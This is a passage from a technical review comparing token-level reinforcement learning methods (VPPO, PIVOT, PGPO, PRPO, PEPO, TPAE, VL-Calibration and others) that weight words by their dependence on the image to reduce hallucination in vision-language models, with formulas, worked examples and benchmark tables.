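where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. TPO multiplies each token's probability by c before making DPO's usual comparison with a reference model. Because of the opposite signs, the loss falls when s rises in either response. TPO therefore rewards dependence on the image directly, whereas VPPO only uses it to decide which words to train.

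Gu and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs. On MMHal-Bench, the share of LLaVA 1.5's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 61% to 58% with DPO and to 51% with TPO. For the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, it fell from 29% to 28% with DPO and to 19% with TPO.

TPO may not work for the reason Gu and colleagues give. It raised the average s of nouns and adjectives in the reference answers from 1.83 to 5.72, but it raised the average for all other words by about as much, from 0.90 to 4.87. TPO also beat DPO when the added noise was zero. Gu and colleagues say this is because their code still lost a little detail when it converted the image to numbers and back. Such a small loss can't hide an object, so some of the gain probably has nothing to do with missing visual evidence.

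### Weight the response, then drop 60% of its words

VPPO starts from the advantage A that GRPO or DAPO gives the whole response, and multiplies it by a weight α based on the response's mean dependence, S̄:

α = 0.9 + (β_max − 0.9) · (S̄ − lowest S̄ in the batch) / (highest S̄ − lowest S̄)

The response that depends least on the image gets a weight of 0.9. The software adjusts the upper limit, β_max, for each batch. The weight also applies to wrong responses, so a response that relied on the image and misread it gets a stronger penalty than one guessed from the text.

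VPPO then ranks the tokens within each response and updates only the 40% that depend most on the image. The table shows how this might affect words from the earlier responses about the white cap, but it leaves out the response weight.

| Word | In the image? | Final answer | Likely dependence | GRPO | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "white" | yes | right | high | +1 | +1 |
| "racket" | no | right | low | +1 | no update |
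| "bench" | yes | wrong | high | −1 | −1 |
| "grey" | no | wrong | high | −1 | −1 |
| "in" | claims nothing | wrong | low | −1 | no update |

VPPO doesn't penalise words that depend little on the image. If "racket" came from the model's learned associations with tennis courts, VPPO no longer reinforces it, but doesn't discourage it either. In a wrong response, VPPO applies the whole penalty to the image-dependent words, including the accurate "bench".

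Ye and colleagues found that words for invented objects depend less on the image, on average, than words for real ones, so VPPO's filter probably skips many of the invented ones. VPPO should work better against misreadings that lead to wrong answers, such as "grey" or a wrong number taken from a diagram.

### Choosing the words by dependence helps

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 questions with checkable answers, mostly from mathematics and science. They tested it on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, geometry, logic and university subjects. The model answered each question eight times, and they scored only the final answer in each response.

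| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| GRPO | 53.1% |
| DAPO | 55.0% |
| DAPO with response weights only | 56.3% |
| DAPO with the token filter only | 57.1% |
| VPPO (both) | 57.5% |
| DAPO, random 40% of tokens | 54.8% |
| DAPO, 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 56.0% |
| VPPO with a soft mask | 56.2% |
| VPPO, scaling rewards instead of advantages | 56.8% |

PAPO, an earlier method that also makes training sensitive to the image but treats all tokens alike, scored 55.3%.

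The random filter drops as many tokens as VPPO's filter but gains nothing on average, so the choice of tokens matters. Extra computing time doesn't explain VPPO's gain either, since DAPO stayed at 55.0% when Huang and colleagues trained it for as long as VPPO.

The entropy filter keeps the tokens the model is least certain about, which works well for text-only reasoning. The table gives the best of the four sizes that Huang and colleagues tried. They argue that this filter misses facts the model reads with confidence, such as a clearly printed number, which has low entropy but depends heavily on the image.

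The soft mask gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.4, instead of keeping some tokens and dropping the rest. It scored no better than response weights alone. In Ye and colleagues' tests, however, smooth weights beat VPPO by 54.7% to 54.1%. Their weighting formula is different, and both gaps are small, so it's unclear whether a hard cut-off is better.

If the response weights scale rewards instead of advantages, they have no effect on wrong answers, whose reward is 0. Among correct answers, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in weight. If four correct responses have weights of 0.95, 1, 1 and 1.05, their advantages become −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, and training punishes a correct answer for depending slightly less on the image. DAPO resamples groups with uniform results, which may remove such cases and could explain why the loss was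 only 0.7 points.

Huang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, but VPPO's scores of 57.5%, 57.4% and 57.7% with 8, 12 and 16 responses per question give a rough idea of the noise. VPPO's 2.5-point gain over DAPO is therefore probably real, but the 0.4 points from adding response weights to the token filter may be chance. Huang and colleagues also compared filter sizes, weight ranges and kinds of image damage on the same eight benchmarks, which probably makes VPPO's advantage look a little larger than it is.

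### Smaller gains elsewhere

With the larger Qwen2.5-VL-32B, VPPO averaged 64.6% and DAPO 63.5%, less than half the gain seen with the smaller model. In Ye and colleagues' rerun on a slightly different set of benchmarks, VPPO beat DAPO by 1.4 points with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 points with the 3-billion-parameter one. The paper on PIVOT, a later method, also reports a rerun of VPPO. *PRPO* lists VPPO scores as well, but those for the 7-billion-parameter model are probably from the same run as Ye and colleagues', since they match on every shared benchmark after rounding and the two papers share an author.

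VPPO did little better than DAPO on questions outside its training subjects. On A-OKVQA, which asks about everyday photographs, both scored 87.9%. On SimpleVQA, a test of factual questions about images, VPPO scored 43.8% and DAPO 42.9%. If VPPO had made the model much better at reading images in general, we would expect a larger difference.

Token filtering failed in *Bridging Perception and Reasoning*, where training on only the 40% most image-dependent tokens reduced accuracy on MathVerse, a benchmark of problems with diagrams, from 50.8% to 44.7%. Huang and colleagues' token filter worked without response weights, so those weights can't explain why one filter worked and the other failed.

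One possible reason is that *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* ranks tokens across the whole batch, so a response that mentions the image only briefly can have nearly all its tokens excluded from training. VPPO keeps 40% of the tokens in every response, and in Huang and colleagues' worked example these include "Since" and "Therefore". Its filter may succeed partly because it still trains some of the words that connect the reasoning steps. The training data also differ: one experiment used 2,100 geometry problems and the other used 39,000 varied questions.

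### Less noise doesn't explain the gain

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for VPPO's success. Training estimates the direction of each update from a limited sample of responses, so the estimate is noisy. They derive

variance with VPPO ≈ k · E[α²] · variance with GRPO

where k is the share of tokens kept and E[α²] is the average squared response weight. With k = 0.4 and weights close to 1, VPPO has about 40% of the variance.

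In their derivation, Huang and colleagues treat the update as a sum of one term per token. If the terms are uncorrelated and equally large, keeping 40% of them leaves 40% of the variance. They also assume that the advantage is independent of the tokens' gradients and of the response weight, and that the average update is small compared with the noise.

The theorem's variance reduction doesn't depend on which tokens VPPO keeps. The random filter should reduce variance just as much, but it didn't improve accuracy. Lower variance helps only if enough of the learning signal remains. A random 40% of the tokens carries about 40% of the average update, but the noise's standard deviation falls only to √0.4, or about 63%, of its original value, so the signal-to-noise ratio gets worse. For VPPO to improve that ratio, its 40% of the tokens must carry more than 63% of the useful update. The benchmark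 results suggest that they may, but the theorem doesn't show it.

The independence assumption is also too strong to describe learning. The gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own responses. If the advantages were independent of these gradients, the average update would also be zero, and the model would learn nothing. The assumption may be acceptable for roughly estimating noise, but a derivation that relies on it can't show that VPPO learns better.

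The terms also differ in size. In a two-word vocabulary, the squared gradient at the output is 0.32 for a word with a probability of 0.6 but only 0.0002 for one with a probability of 0.99, so dropping highly predictable words removes very little noise.

### What happens to the function words?

For the same reason, leaving function words such as "the" and "of" out of the update should do little direct harm to fluency. The model usually gives these words a probability close to 1, so ordinary training barely changes their probabilities either. VPPO also has the advantage of not penalising a response's grammar just because the answer was wrong.

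But VPPO also has trouble correcting grammatical errors. Training on other words can still change how the model uses "the". If the model began to write "the the cap", the second "the" would probably depend little on the image, so the filter would drop it. If the response failed, only other words would be penalised. VPPO also has no KL penalty to limit such changes.

Without a penalty on entropy, Huang and colleagues' DAPO model began to produce a meaningless mixture of languages and code fragments during training, and its average accuracy was 49.0%. Adding the penalty, which stops the model from spreading its probability over too many words, prevented this and raised accuracy to 55.0%. VPPO used the same penalty. Huang and colleagues describe VPPO as inherently more robust than DAPO, but they show no VPPO run without the penalty, so its readable text may be due to the penalty and not the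 filter. Ye and colleagues' method, which gives low-dependence words less weight, trained stably without an entropy penalty.

Huang and colleagues' benchmarks check only the final answer, so a clumsy response with the right answer gets full marks. They don't measure fluency or count invented objects, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested VPPO on detailed captions. In their three worked examples, VPPO's responses read naturally and reach the right answer, but they compare these with failures by three other models, not by their DAPO model. Only one of those failures clearly begins with a misread figure, and the other two are mistakes in algebra and geometry.

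## PIVOT and related methods: moving credit from unsupported to supported words

VPPO leaves a word like "racket" out of the update but never penalises the model for it. *Anchoring What Matters* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PIVOT, which also compares the model's predictions given the true image with its predictions given a damaged copy. PIVOT's score can be negative, so words that the image makes less likely lose credit, while those it makes more likely gain credit.

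### A score with a sign

Let p be the probability of the word the model wrote, given the true image, and q its probability given a copy with about 60% of the patches blacked out. The score is

c = 1 − q/p

Some invented probabilities show how it behaves.

| Word | p | q | c | Effect of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bench" (real) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | makes the word more likely |
| "the" | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | none |
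| "racket" (invented) | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1 | makes the word less likely |

The score can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. In the earlier white cap example, the model gave "grey" a probability of 0.1 with the true image and 0.5 with the damaged one, so "grey" scores −4.

In VPPO, "grey" ranked above "white", because a large fall in probability counts there as strong dependence. PIVOT counts the fall against the word.

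The formula is equivalent to c = (p − q)/p, the drop in probability divided by p. The plain drop, p − q, did badly in VPPO and also in *PRPO*, where its average accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 58.8% for the KL divergence. But those two methods use the score to decide how strongly to train on a word, so a word that the image makes less likely gets little training. PIVOT adds the score to the advantage, so a negative score lowers the word's credit.

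### Why the scores average to zero

In the same two-word example, "white" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so it scores 0.44, while "grey" scores −4. The model writes "white" nine times out of ten, so the average score is 0.9 × 0.44 − 0.1 × 4 = 0. This works for any vocabulary:

Σ p(1 − q/p) = Σ p − Σ q = 1 − 1 = 0

Song and colleagues chose this score over the more obvious log(p/q), whose average is the KL divergence, which is never negative. Adding log(p/q) to the advantage would give the average token a bonus, which could encourage longer responses. With c, the gains and losses at each position cancel out, so the score only redistributes credit.

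The balance holds over many samples at one position, not within a single response. A response with many positive scores gains credit overall.

Song and colleagues also show that simply adding the score to the advantage pushes each word's logit up or down in proportion to p − q, which is +0.4 for "white" and −0.4 for "grey". Because this expression doesn't include the correct answer, the score strengthens the model's existing interpretation of the image, whether or not it is correct.

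### Credit for later words, and a rule about signs

A word such as "Since" can introduce a step that depends on the image, even though the word itself may not. PIVOT therefore adds a term F, the weighted average of c over the next 32 tokens. Each token has 0.8 times the weight of the one before it, so the first ten carry about 89% of the total weight.

A gate, u = 1 − exp(−H/H̄), limits this term to words the model was unsure about. H is the token's entropy and H̄ is the average entropy in the batch. The gate is 0 for a word the model was certain of and 0.63 for one with average entropy. The full score and the new advantage are

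U = c + 0.5 · detrend(uF)

A′ = A + β|A|U

Detrending fits a straight line to uF across the positions in a response and subtracts it. Song and colleagues added this step because the term sometimes encouraged overly long responses in early experiments. A final rule keeps A′ from falling below zero in a correct response or rising above zero in a wrong one.

This is the same kind of formula as Perceval's, except that Perceval can only subtract. The table uses β = 0.5 for illustration and leaves out the term for later words.

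| Word | c | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bench" | 0.75 | +1.38 | −0.63 |
| "the" | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| "racket" | −1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| "grey" | −4 | 0 (−1 without the sign rule) | −3 |

"Bench" now gets a smaller penalty when its response fails for another reason. "Racket" is still rewarded when its response is correct, but if it is equally common in correct and wrong responses, its average advantage is −0.5. Training then discourages it, which ordinary GRPO would not do.

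The sign rule slightly changes the average advantage. If "white" and "grey" appeared only in correct responses, their average would be 1.1 instead of 1, because the rule cancels part of the deduction for "grey".

The proof that c averages to zero also raises a problem for F. Whichever word the model writes now, the score at every later position still averages to zero over the words it could write there, so F averages to zero after both good and bad words. F can favour particular words only indirectly, for example because |A| differs between correct and wrong responses when the group isn't evenly split. We expect F to add mostly noise.

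### The misread digit

Song and colleagues interpret a score near or below zero as a possible sign of hallucination. This interpretation fits the racket example but not the misread gauge from the first section. The gauge showed 10, but the model output "70", with a probability of 0.60 given the image and 0.02 without it. The false digit therefore scores 0.97, close to the maximum.

With β = 0.5, the misread gauge value "70" gets −0.52 in a wrong response, while "the" gets −1. PIVOT therefore penalises the misreading that caused the failure about half as much as the harmless words around it. If the model misreads the gauge but still reaches the right answer, "70" gets +1.48.

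The damage is limited because the true digit gets a similar bonus. If "10" has a probability of 0.38 with the image and 0.02 without it, it scores 0.95 and gets +1.47 in a correct response. The gap between the two readings is still about 2, as under GRPO, so training still favours the true one. But PIVOT's bonus raises the probability of both readings while lowering that of other words, and it gives the more common reading a larger boost, even if that reading is wrong.

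Errors of this kind are common. *PRPO* attributes most of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on MathVerse to misperceiving the figure, including reading wrong numbers from it. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* reports a test of 6,400 responses from InternVL2.5-4B. Of the incorrect ones, 69% lacked dependence on the image, the question or both. The other 31% depended on both, so a dependence score would not have flagged them.

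### Most of PIVOT's gain doesn't come from the signed score

PIVOT also has a separate experience replay component, which stores correct responses from earlier in training and brings back questions that the model gets right about half the time. For each question, it picks a stored response with low entropy and high visual dependence. An extra loss then trains the model to assign higher probability to its new correct responses than to the stored one, and lower probability to its new wrong responses.

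Song and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the 2,101 geometry problems in the Geometry3K training set. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.06% |
| Replay only | 48.88% |
| Token weighting only | 49.91% |
| Replay, and weighting by c without later words | 49.17% |
| Replay and full token weighting (PIVOT) | 51.25% |

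Token weighting alone adds 3.85 points on average, but almost half of this gain comes from one benchmark. That benchmark tests counting objects in computer-generated scenes, and accuracy on it rose from 50.75% to 65.94%. Without it, the average gain is 2.2 points.

The fourth row is more surprising. When replay is already in use, weighting by c adds only 0.29 points, even though it has a clear mathematical justification. The term for later words, which should average out to noise, adds another 2.08. Perhaps F helps through the uneven groups, or the difference between the runs is partly chance. A run with c alone and no replay would help explain the result, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

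With a larger training set, ViRL39K, the gain over DAPO shrank to 1.69 points (55.68% versus 53.99%). PAPO, which treats all tokens alike, reached 55.23% in the same comparison.

Song and colleagues' only direct test of hallucination is HallusionBench, whose questions are designed to expose models that rely on expectations or are misled by visual illusions. The untrained model scored 51.76%, DAPO 56.02% and PIVOT 57.64%. The improvement is encouraging because the training data contained only geometry problems. But HallusionBench scores only the answers, not the wording of explanations, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of token weighting from that of replay.

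### PGPO: more for some words, less for others

Ye and colleagues' method, PGPO, multiplies the advantage instead of adding to it. It compresses each token's dependence S to log(1 + S) and rescales the result within the response, so that the least dependent token gets I = 0 and the most dependent gets I = 1. The initial weight is

I/τ if I is below τ, otherwise 1 + β(I − τ)/(1 − τ)

with τ = 0.4 and β = 2. PGPO then scales the weights to average 1 within the response, so its total credit stays the same.

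Because most tokens depend very little on the image, this can concentrate credit heavily on a few of them. Suppose that in a response of 100 tokens, 80 have I = 0.05, 15 have I = 0.4 and 5 have I = 1. The final weights per token for these three groups are 0.31, 2.5 and 7.5.

If the misread "70" is one of those five and the response fails, its penalty is 7.5 times the usual size, so PGPO handles the misread number much better than PIVOT does. But neither method's score distinguishes a misread number from a correctly read one. PGPO gives a correctly read number in the same response the same penalty, whereas PIVOT would partly protect it.

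Ye and colleagues tested simpler versions on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

| Training | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 58.76% | 27.20% |
| Only extra weight for dependent words | 59.04% | 28.15% |
| Only less weight for the others | 60.34% | 28.71% |
| PGPO without conserved credit | 60.18% | 28.10% |
| PGPO | 62.06% | 29.33% |

Reducing the weight of words that depend less on the image seems to matter more than increasing the weight of the others. Keeping the total weight constant also matters, perhaps because changing it upsets the balance between positive and negative advantages. The settings affect accuracy too. Raising τ to 0.6 reduced accuracy on MathVerse to 56.11%, below DAPO's.

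### PRPO: does a tiny change to the image matter?

PRPO adds a test of stability. It measures S with a heavily masked image and S′ with pixel noise too faint for a person to notice. The score is roughly

R = S · max(0, 1 − S′/S)

A token that reacts as strongly to the faint noise as to the mask gets zero. An S-shaped curve then turns R into a weight for the advantage:

weight = m + (M − m) / (1 + exp(−k(R − μ)))

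where m = 0.1, M = 4, k = 2 and μ is a threshold taken from the distribution of R.

A token can also be stable and still be wrong. If the model misreads a number as "70" and is just as confident after a slight change to the pixels, the wrong number keeps its high score. In *PRPO*'s lexical analysis, digits are common among both the stable and the unstable tokens.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full method averaged 62.5%. Without the stability test it averaged 61.2%, and without the S-shaped curve 60.2%.

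However, the formula does not seem to do what the paper describes, which is to lower the weight towards 0.1 for words that don't depend on the image. Most tokens have an R below 0.1, so μ must also be very small, and a token with R = 0 then gets a weight of about 1.9 to 2. Every word is therefore trained at roughly double strength or more, and those that depend most on the image at up to four times.

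The experiments with m add to the doubt, because setting it to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave average scores of 60.0%, 61.9% and 58.4% on seven benchmarks, although each increase in m changes the weight at R = 0 by less than 0.03. Either the code rescales R first, or results vary by several points between training runs. If they vary that much, the 1.3-point difference in the stability test could be due to chance.

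### PEPO: similarity instead of a second image

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought*, avoid damaged images altogether. Their method, PEPO, uses the hidden states, which are the vectors the model computes for each token at every layer. For each word, it takes the average cosine similarity between the word's vectors and those of the image. It combines this similarity, V, with the entropy H, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

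g = V + H − mean(V + H)

w = T · softmax((1 + α tanh g) · V)

A′ = ((1 − λ) + λw) · A

T is the number of tokens, so the weights average 1, and λ rises from 0 to 1 during training.

PEPO needs no second pass, so it adds less than 1% to the training time, compared with about 11% for PGPO, 18% for PRPO and 23% for PIVOT. But similarity is a less direct measure of a word's dependence on the image, because the word's vector can resemble those of the image even if the image did not influence the choice of word. Li, Kuang and colleagues found that removing the image changed the vectors of high-similarity words more than those of high-entropy words, so the similarity score does carry some information about dependence.

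The weights are mild. At α = 0.05, no word can have more than about 2.9 times the weight of another. Entropy can change a weight by only about 5% at this setting, so it is odd that entropy seems to help so much in the ablation, which uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the Geometry3K validation questions.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.00% |
| Entropy only | 20.18% |
| Similarity only | 21.07% |
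| Both (PEPO) | 22.80% |
| Both, without the gradual rise in λ | 19.80% |

PEPO's main results give 21.91% for what appears to be the same test, so about half of the gain from adding entropy may be noise. Across five tests, similarity alone averaged 36.17% and the best combination 36.70%, compared with 32.64% for GRPO. Similarity therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the last row suggests that the benefit also depends on introducing the weights slowly.

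PEPO also shortened responses, from 104 to 85 tokens on visual puzzles and from 77 to 64 on object-location tasks. Accuracy rose on both, so the shorter responses apparently didn't omit anything needed for the answer.

### Using correct responses as the standard

In *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation*, Zhang and Liao (2026) come closest to addressing the misread digit. They sampled 12,800 responses to 100 questions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In correct responses, the model became more certain as its dependence on the image increased. In incorrect responses, it remained uncertain about what the image showed, even when its dependence on the image was high.

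Their method, TPAE, looks for this pattern. For each question, it collects the dependence and entropy of every distinct word in the correct responses and fits a two-dimensional normal distribution to them. It then measures how far each use of the word lies from the centre of its distribution. This distance, M, takes the spread of the data into account, much like a number of standard deviations. The new advantage is

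A′ = A + sigmoid(min(0, 3.03 − M)) − 0.5

Words within 3.03 of the centre keep their advantage. At M = 5 the penalty is 0.38, and it can never exceed 0.5.

Unlike PIVOT's adjustment, TPAE's penalty doesn't shrink with the size of the advantage, |A|. When seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +0.38, so a large enough penalty makes an unusual word's advantage negative. With GRPO, TPAE can penalise words even when every response is correct, while PIVOT and Perceval have no effect in that case.

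Zhang and Liao asked three annotators to examine 200 outlying words, each from a different wrong response. The annotators classified 68.5% as perception errors, 18.8% as reasoning errors and 3.7% as harmless. This is good evidence that the outliers are often errors, and that words can depend on the image and still be wrong. But the annotators didn't examine ordinary words from the same responses, so the check doesn't show how many errors TPAE misses.

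TPAE could easily miss "70". It doesn't penalise a word that never occurs in a correct response, because it has nothing to compare the word with, so it wouldn't penalise "70" if only the wrong responses contained it. A confident misreading may also look just like a correct one. If the data follow a normal distribution, the threshold flags 1% of words by chance, or about four in a correct response of average length.

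With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TPAE raised GRPO's average from 43.86% to 47.63% and DAPO's from 44.97% to 48.71%. The gains were smaller with the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, at 2.30 points over GRPO and 2.50 over DAPO. Changing the threshold lowered the 47.63% average to 46.96% at 2.45 and 47.34% at 3.26. Zhang and Liao don't test entropy or dependence alone, so it isn't clear that TPAE needs both.

### TTIQ: training without correct answers

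TTIQ, the method from *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning*, adapts a model to a new task using 20 questions without answers. It measures how much the log-probability of each word drops when the image is blank, and how much it drops when the question is hidden. It converts both drops to percentile ranks and takes the lower one, g, so a word must depend on both inputs to score well. The weight of each word is proportional to 0.2 + 0.8g, with an average of 1 within the response:

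A′ = wA if A is positive, otherwise A′ = A

In a penalised response, "70" and "the" therefore get the same penalty. This avoids PIVOT's overly light penalty on the misread digit, but it also removes any protection for true words.

The bigger risk is that TTIQ won't penalise a confident misreading at all, because such a response meets all its conditions for reward. TTIQ has no correct answers to check against, so it rewards responses that depend on both the image and the question and in which the model is confident.

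Weighting the words made little difference. On four tasks with InternVL2.5-4B, accuracy was 56.40% when every word in a response got equal credit and 57.14% with the weights. The untrained model scored 48.57%, so most of the improvement came from the reward for the whole response. Some of the improvement may also come from formatting, because the tests require an exact match. With TTRV, an earlier method, 72.3% of the apparent corrections only changed the form of an answer that was already right, such as "A car" to "Car".

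### What the percentages are measured against

The reported gains of these methods aren't comparable, because some are measured against an untrained model and others against a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Method | Advertised gain | Compared with | Gain over DAPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPPO | 19.2% | untrained model, in points | 2.5 |
| PIVOT | 11.27% | DAPO's score, as a relative increase | 5.2 |
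| PGPO | 18.7% | untrained models, in points | 2.2 (3B), 2.0 (7B) |
| PRPO | 23.3% and 21.1% | untrained models, in points | 4.3 (3B), 11.9 (7B) |
| PEPO | 3.67 points (4.06 in its results table) | GRPO | 0.45 (Qwen), 5.15 (InternVL) |
| TPAE | 3.74 points | DAPO | 3.74 |

Even the last column depends on how well DAPO was trained. PRPO's gain of 11.9 points is large partly because its DAPO model scored only 50.6%, well below the 56.9% of plain GRPO. DAPO probably collapsed during training, as it did in Ye and colleagues' experiments with the same model. Ye and colleagues reported DAPO's best result from before the collapse, which was 67.95% on MathVerse, where PRPO's DAPO model scored 55.6%. PRPO's gain over VPPO is 1.7 points. DAPO also did worse than GRPO in PEPO's experiments with InternVL, which makes the gain of 5.15 points look larger than it should.

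The entropy penalty helps prevent such collapses. Huang and colleagues used it for both VPPO and DAPO, but Ye and colleagues apparently used it for VPPO and not for DAPO, so some of VPPO's lead in their rerun may come from the penalty.

Song and colleagues gave every model the same penalty. After training the 3-billion-parameter model on ViRL39K, they measured 53.83% for VPPO and 53.99% for DAPO, so VPPO's advantage disappeared. Huang and colleagues had used the same training set but larger models. But on Geometry3K, VPPO beat DAPO by 2.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 3.2 points with the 7-billion-parameter model. VPPO's benefit seems to depend on the model and the training data, though with only one run of each method, it's unclear how much of the variation is chance.

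## VL-Calibration: penalising visual claims made with little visual certainty

TPAE's developers found that a model can depend heavily on an image and still be unsure what the image shows. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) combines dependence and uncertainty into one score, called visual certainty. The score is used to train the model to state how confident it is in what it sees, and to adjust the penalty on individual words when a response does badly.

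### Two confidences and a certainty score

The model writes its response in two parts, first a description of the image and then its reasoning. It also gives each part a confidence from 0 to 10. The software rescales these to c_vis and c_reas, which lie between 0 and 1, and combines them with the harmonic mean:

Φ = 2 · c_vis · c_reas / (c_vis + c_reas)

The lower confidence dominates. With 0.9 and 0.1, Φ is 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

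The training data contain correct answers but no correct descriptions, so there is no label for c_vis. To estimate one, Xiao and colleagues run the description through the model twice, once with the true image and once with 80% of its patches masked. D is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, and H is the average entropy with the true image. Visual certainty is

S = log(D + ε) − log(H + ε)

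where ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. S is high when the model relies on the image and is sure of its words. The software standardises S across the batch and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which gives S̃. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − 2(Φ − y)² − 0.4(c_vis − S̃)²

The last term rewards the model for reporting its certainty accurately, not for being certain. It doesn't penalise a vague description as long as c_vis is low. Standardising also keeps the average S̃ near one half in every batch, whether most of the descriptions are right or wrong. S̃ therefore ranks descriptions against each other and isn't a probability that a description is true.

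### Which word gets the larger penalty

The reward applies to the whole response. The token-level part of VL-Calibration changes the advantage A of each token in the description, but only when A is negative:

A′ = A · (1 + 0.1(1 − 2S̃ₜ))

S̃ₜ is the certainty of token t, standardised within the response. The penalty can vary only between 0.9 and 1.1 times its usual size. Reasoning tokens, and all tokens in responses with a positive advantage, keep the unmodified advantage A.

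Suppose the model describes the woman on the tennis court as "holding a racket in front of the bench in a grey cap" and answers "grey". The bench is real, but there is no racket and the cap is white. The table uses an advantage of −1 and made-up values of D and H. In this response, S has a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.39.

| Word | In the image? | D | H | S | S̃ₜ | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
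| "bench" | yes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.82 | −0.94 |
| "racket" | no | 0.05 | 0.8 | −2.77 | 0.18 | −1.06 |
| "grey" | no | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.39 | 0.82 | −0.94 |
| "the" | claims nothing | 0.003 | 0.056 | −2.93 | 0.17 | −1.07 |

"Racket" gets a penalty about 14% larger than "bench", as intended. But "grey", the error that made the answer wrong, gets the same reduced penalty as "bench", because the model took it from the image and was fairly sure of it, as with the misread gauge. "The" gets as large a penalty as "racket", because only the ratio of D to H matters, even when both are tiny. Something similar happens in a real example from Xiao and colleagues, where the tokens with the least visual certainty include "while" and "indicating" as well as "highest" and "negative".

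The adjustment is also weak. If "racket" appears equally often in responses with advantages of +1 and −1, its average advantage is −0.03, compared with −0.1 for Perceval at its usual setting.

A response can get a negative advantage even when its answer is correct. The confidence terms make rewards differ even when all eight responses in a group are correct, so the group still contributes to training, unlike in Perceval. The responses with the least accurate confidence then get negative advantages, and training discourages their descriptions even if every word is true.

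### Much better calibration, slightly better accuracy

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 questions from ViRL39K, the dataset used for VPPO, and tested them on 13 reasoning benchmarks. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers across groups of answers with similar confidence. An ECE of zero means, for example, that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

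| | 4 billion: accuracy | 4 billion: ECE | 8 billion: accuracy | 8 billion: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.6% | 0.421 | 61.0% | 0.401 |
| Strongest earlier method | 70.4% | 0.167 | 73.1% | 0.171 |
| VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.098 | 76.1% | 0.071 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from reinforcement learning in general, and VL-Calibration adds two to three points. The improvement in calibration is larger and also appears in another model family. With InternVL3.5-4B, VL-Calibration reached an ECE of 0.103 and an accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 0.209 and 65.6% for RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence for the whole answer.

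The ablation builds up from RLCR on the smaller Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two confidences, no certainty reward | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Certainty from entropy only | 68.8% | 0.723 | 0.119 |
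| Certainty from dependence only | 70.9% | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Certainty from both | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Both, with token reweighting | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |

Asking for two confidence scores does nothing by itself. The certainty reward accounts for most of the better calibration, and token reweighting adds 1.2 points of accuracy and lowers the ECE by a further 0.023. Reweighting changes some penalties by at most 10%, so such a clear effect would be surprising. Xiao and colleagues report significance tests, but these compare the full method with RLCR and repeat only the sampling of answers, not the training. Changing how much of the image is masked had a much larger effect. Masking 50% instead of 80% lowered accuracy to 68.2%, and masking all of it lowered accuracy to 69.1%, both below RLCR. The benefit of reweighting could therefore be noise between training runs.

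### Does the confidence reflect what the model saw?

None of the 13 benchmarks counts invented objects in descriptions, so the evidence on hallucination is indirect. Xiao and colleagues generated 1,500 captions with the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and used Gemini-3-Pro to judge which were correct. A correct caption had higher visual certainty than an incorrect one about 75% of the time. This makes visual certainty useful for ranking whole captions, but it doesn't validate the scores of single words.

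They also removed the images from a set of mathematical problems that can't be solved without them.

| Average confidence | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The trained model clearly responds to a missing image, but a misread image is harder to detect. Xiao and colleagues found that false perceptions were the most common cause of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.4.

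The certainty reward may even encourage high confidence in such misreadings. If the model mistakenly but confidently sees a grey cap, S̃ might be 0.82, and the reward pulls c_vis towards that value. Because the answer is wrong, the calibration term pulls Φ towards zero. The model can satisfy both by setting c_vis to 0.8 and c_reas to 0. This attributes a perception error to reasoning, although the separate confidences were supposed to show which of the two had failed.

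This is less of a problem for a method that compares confidence with correct answers. *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains the model to give correct responses higher confidence than wrong ones to the same question, and to lower its confidence when the image is corrupted. This penalises a confident misreading that leads to a wrong answer, but not one that leads to a correct answer.

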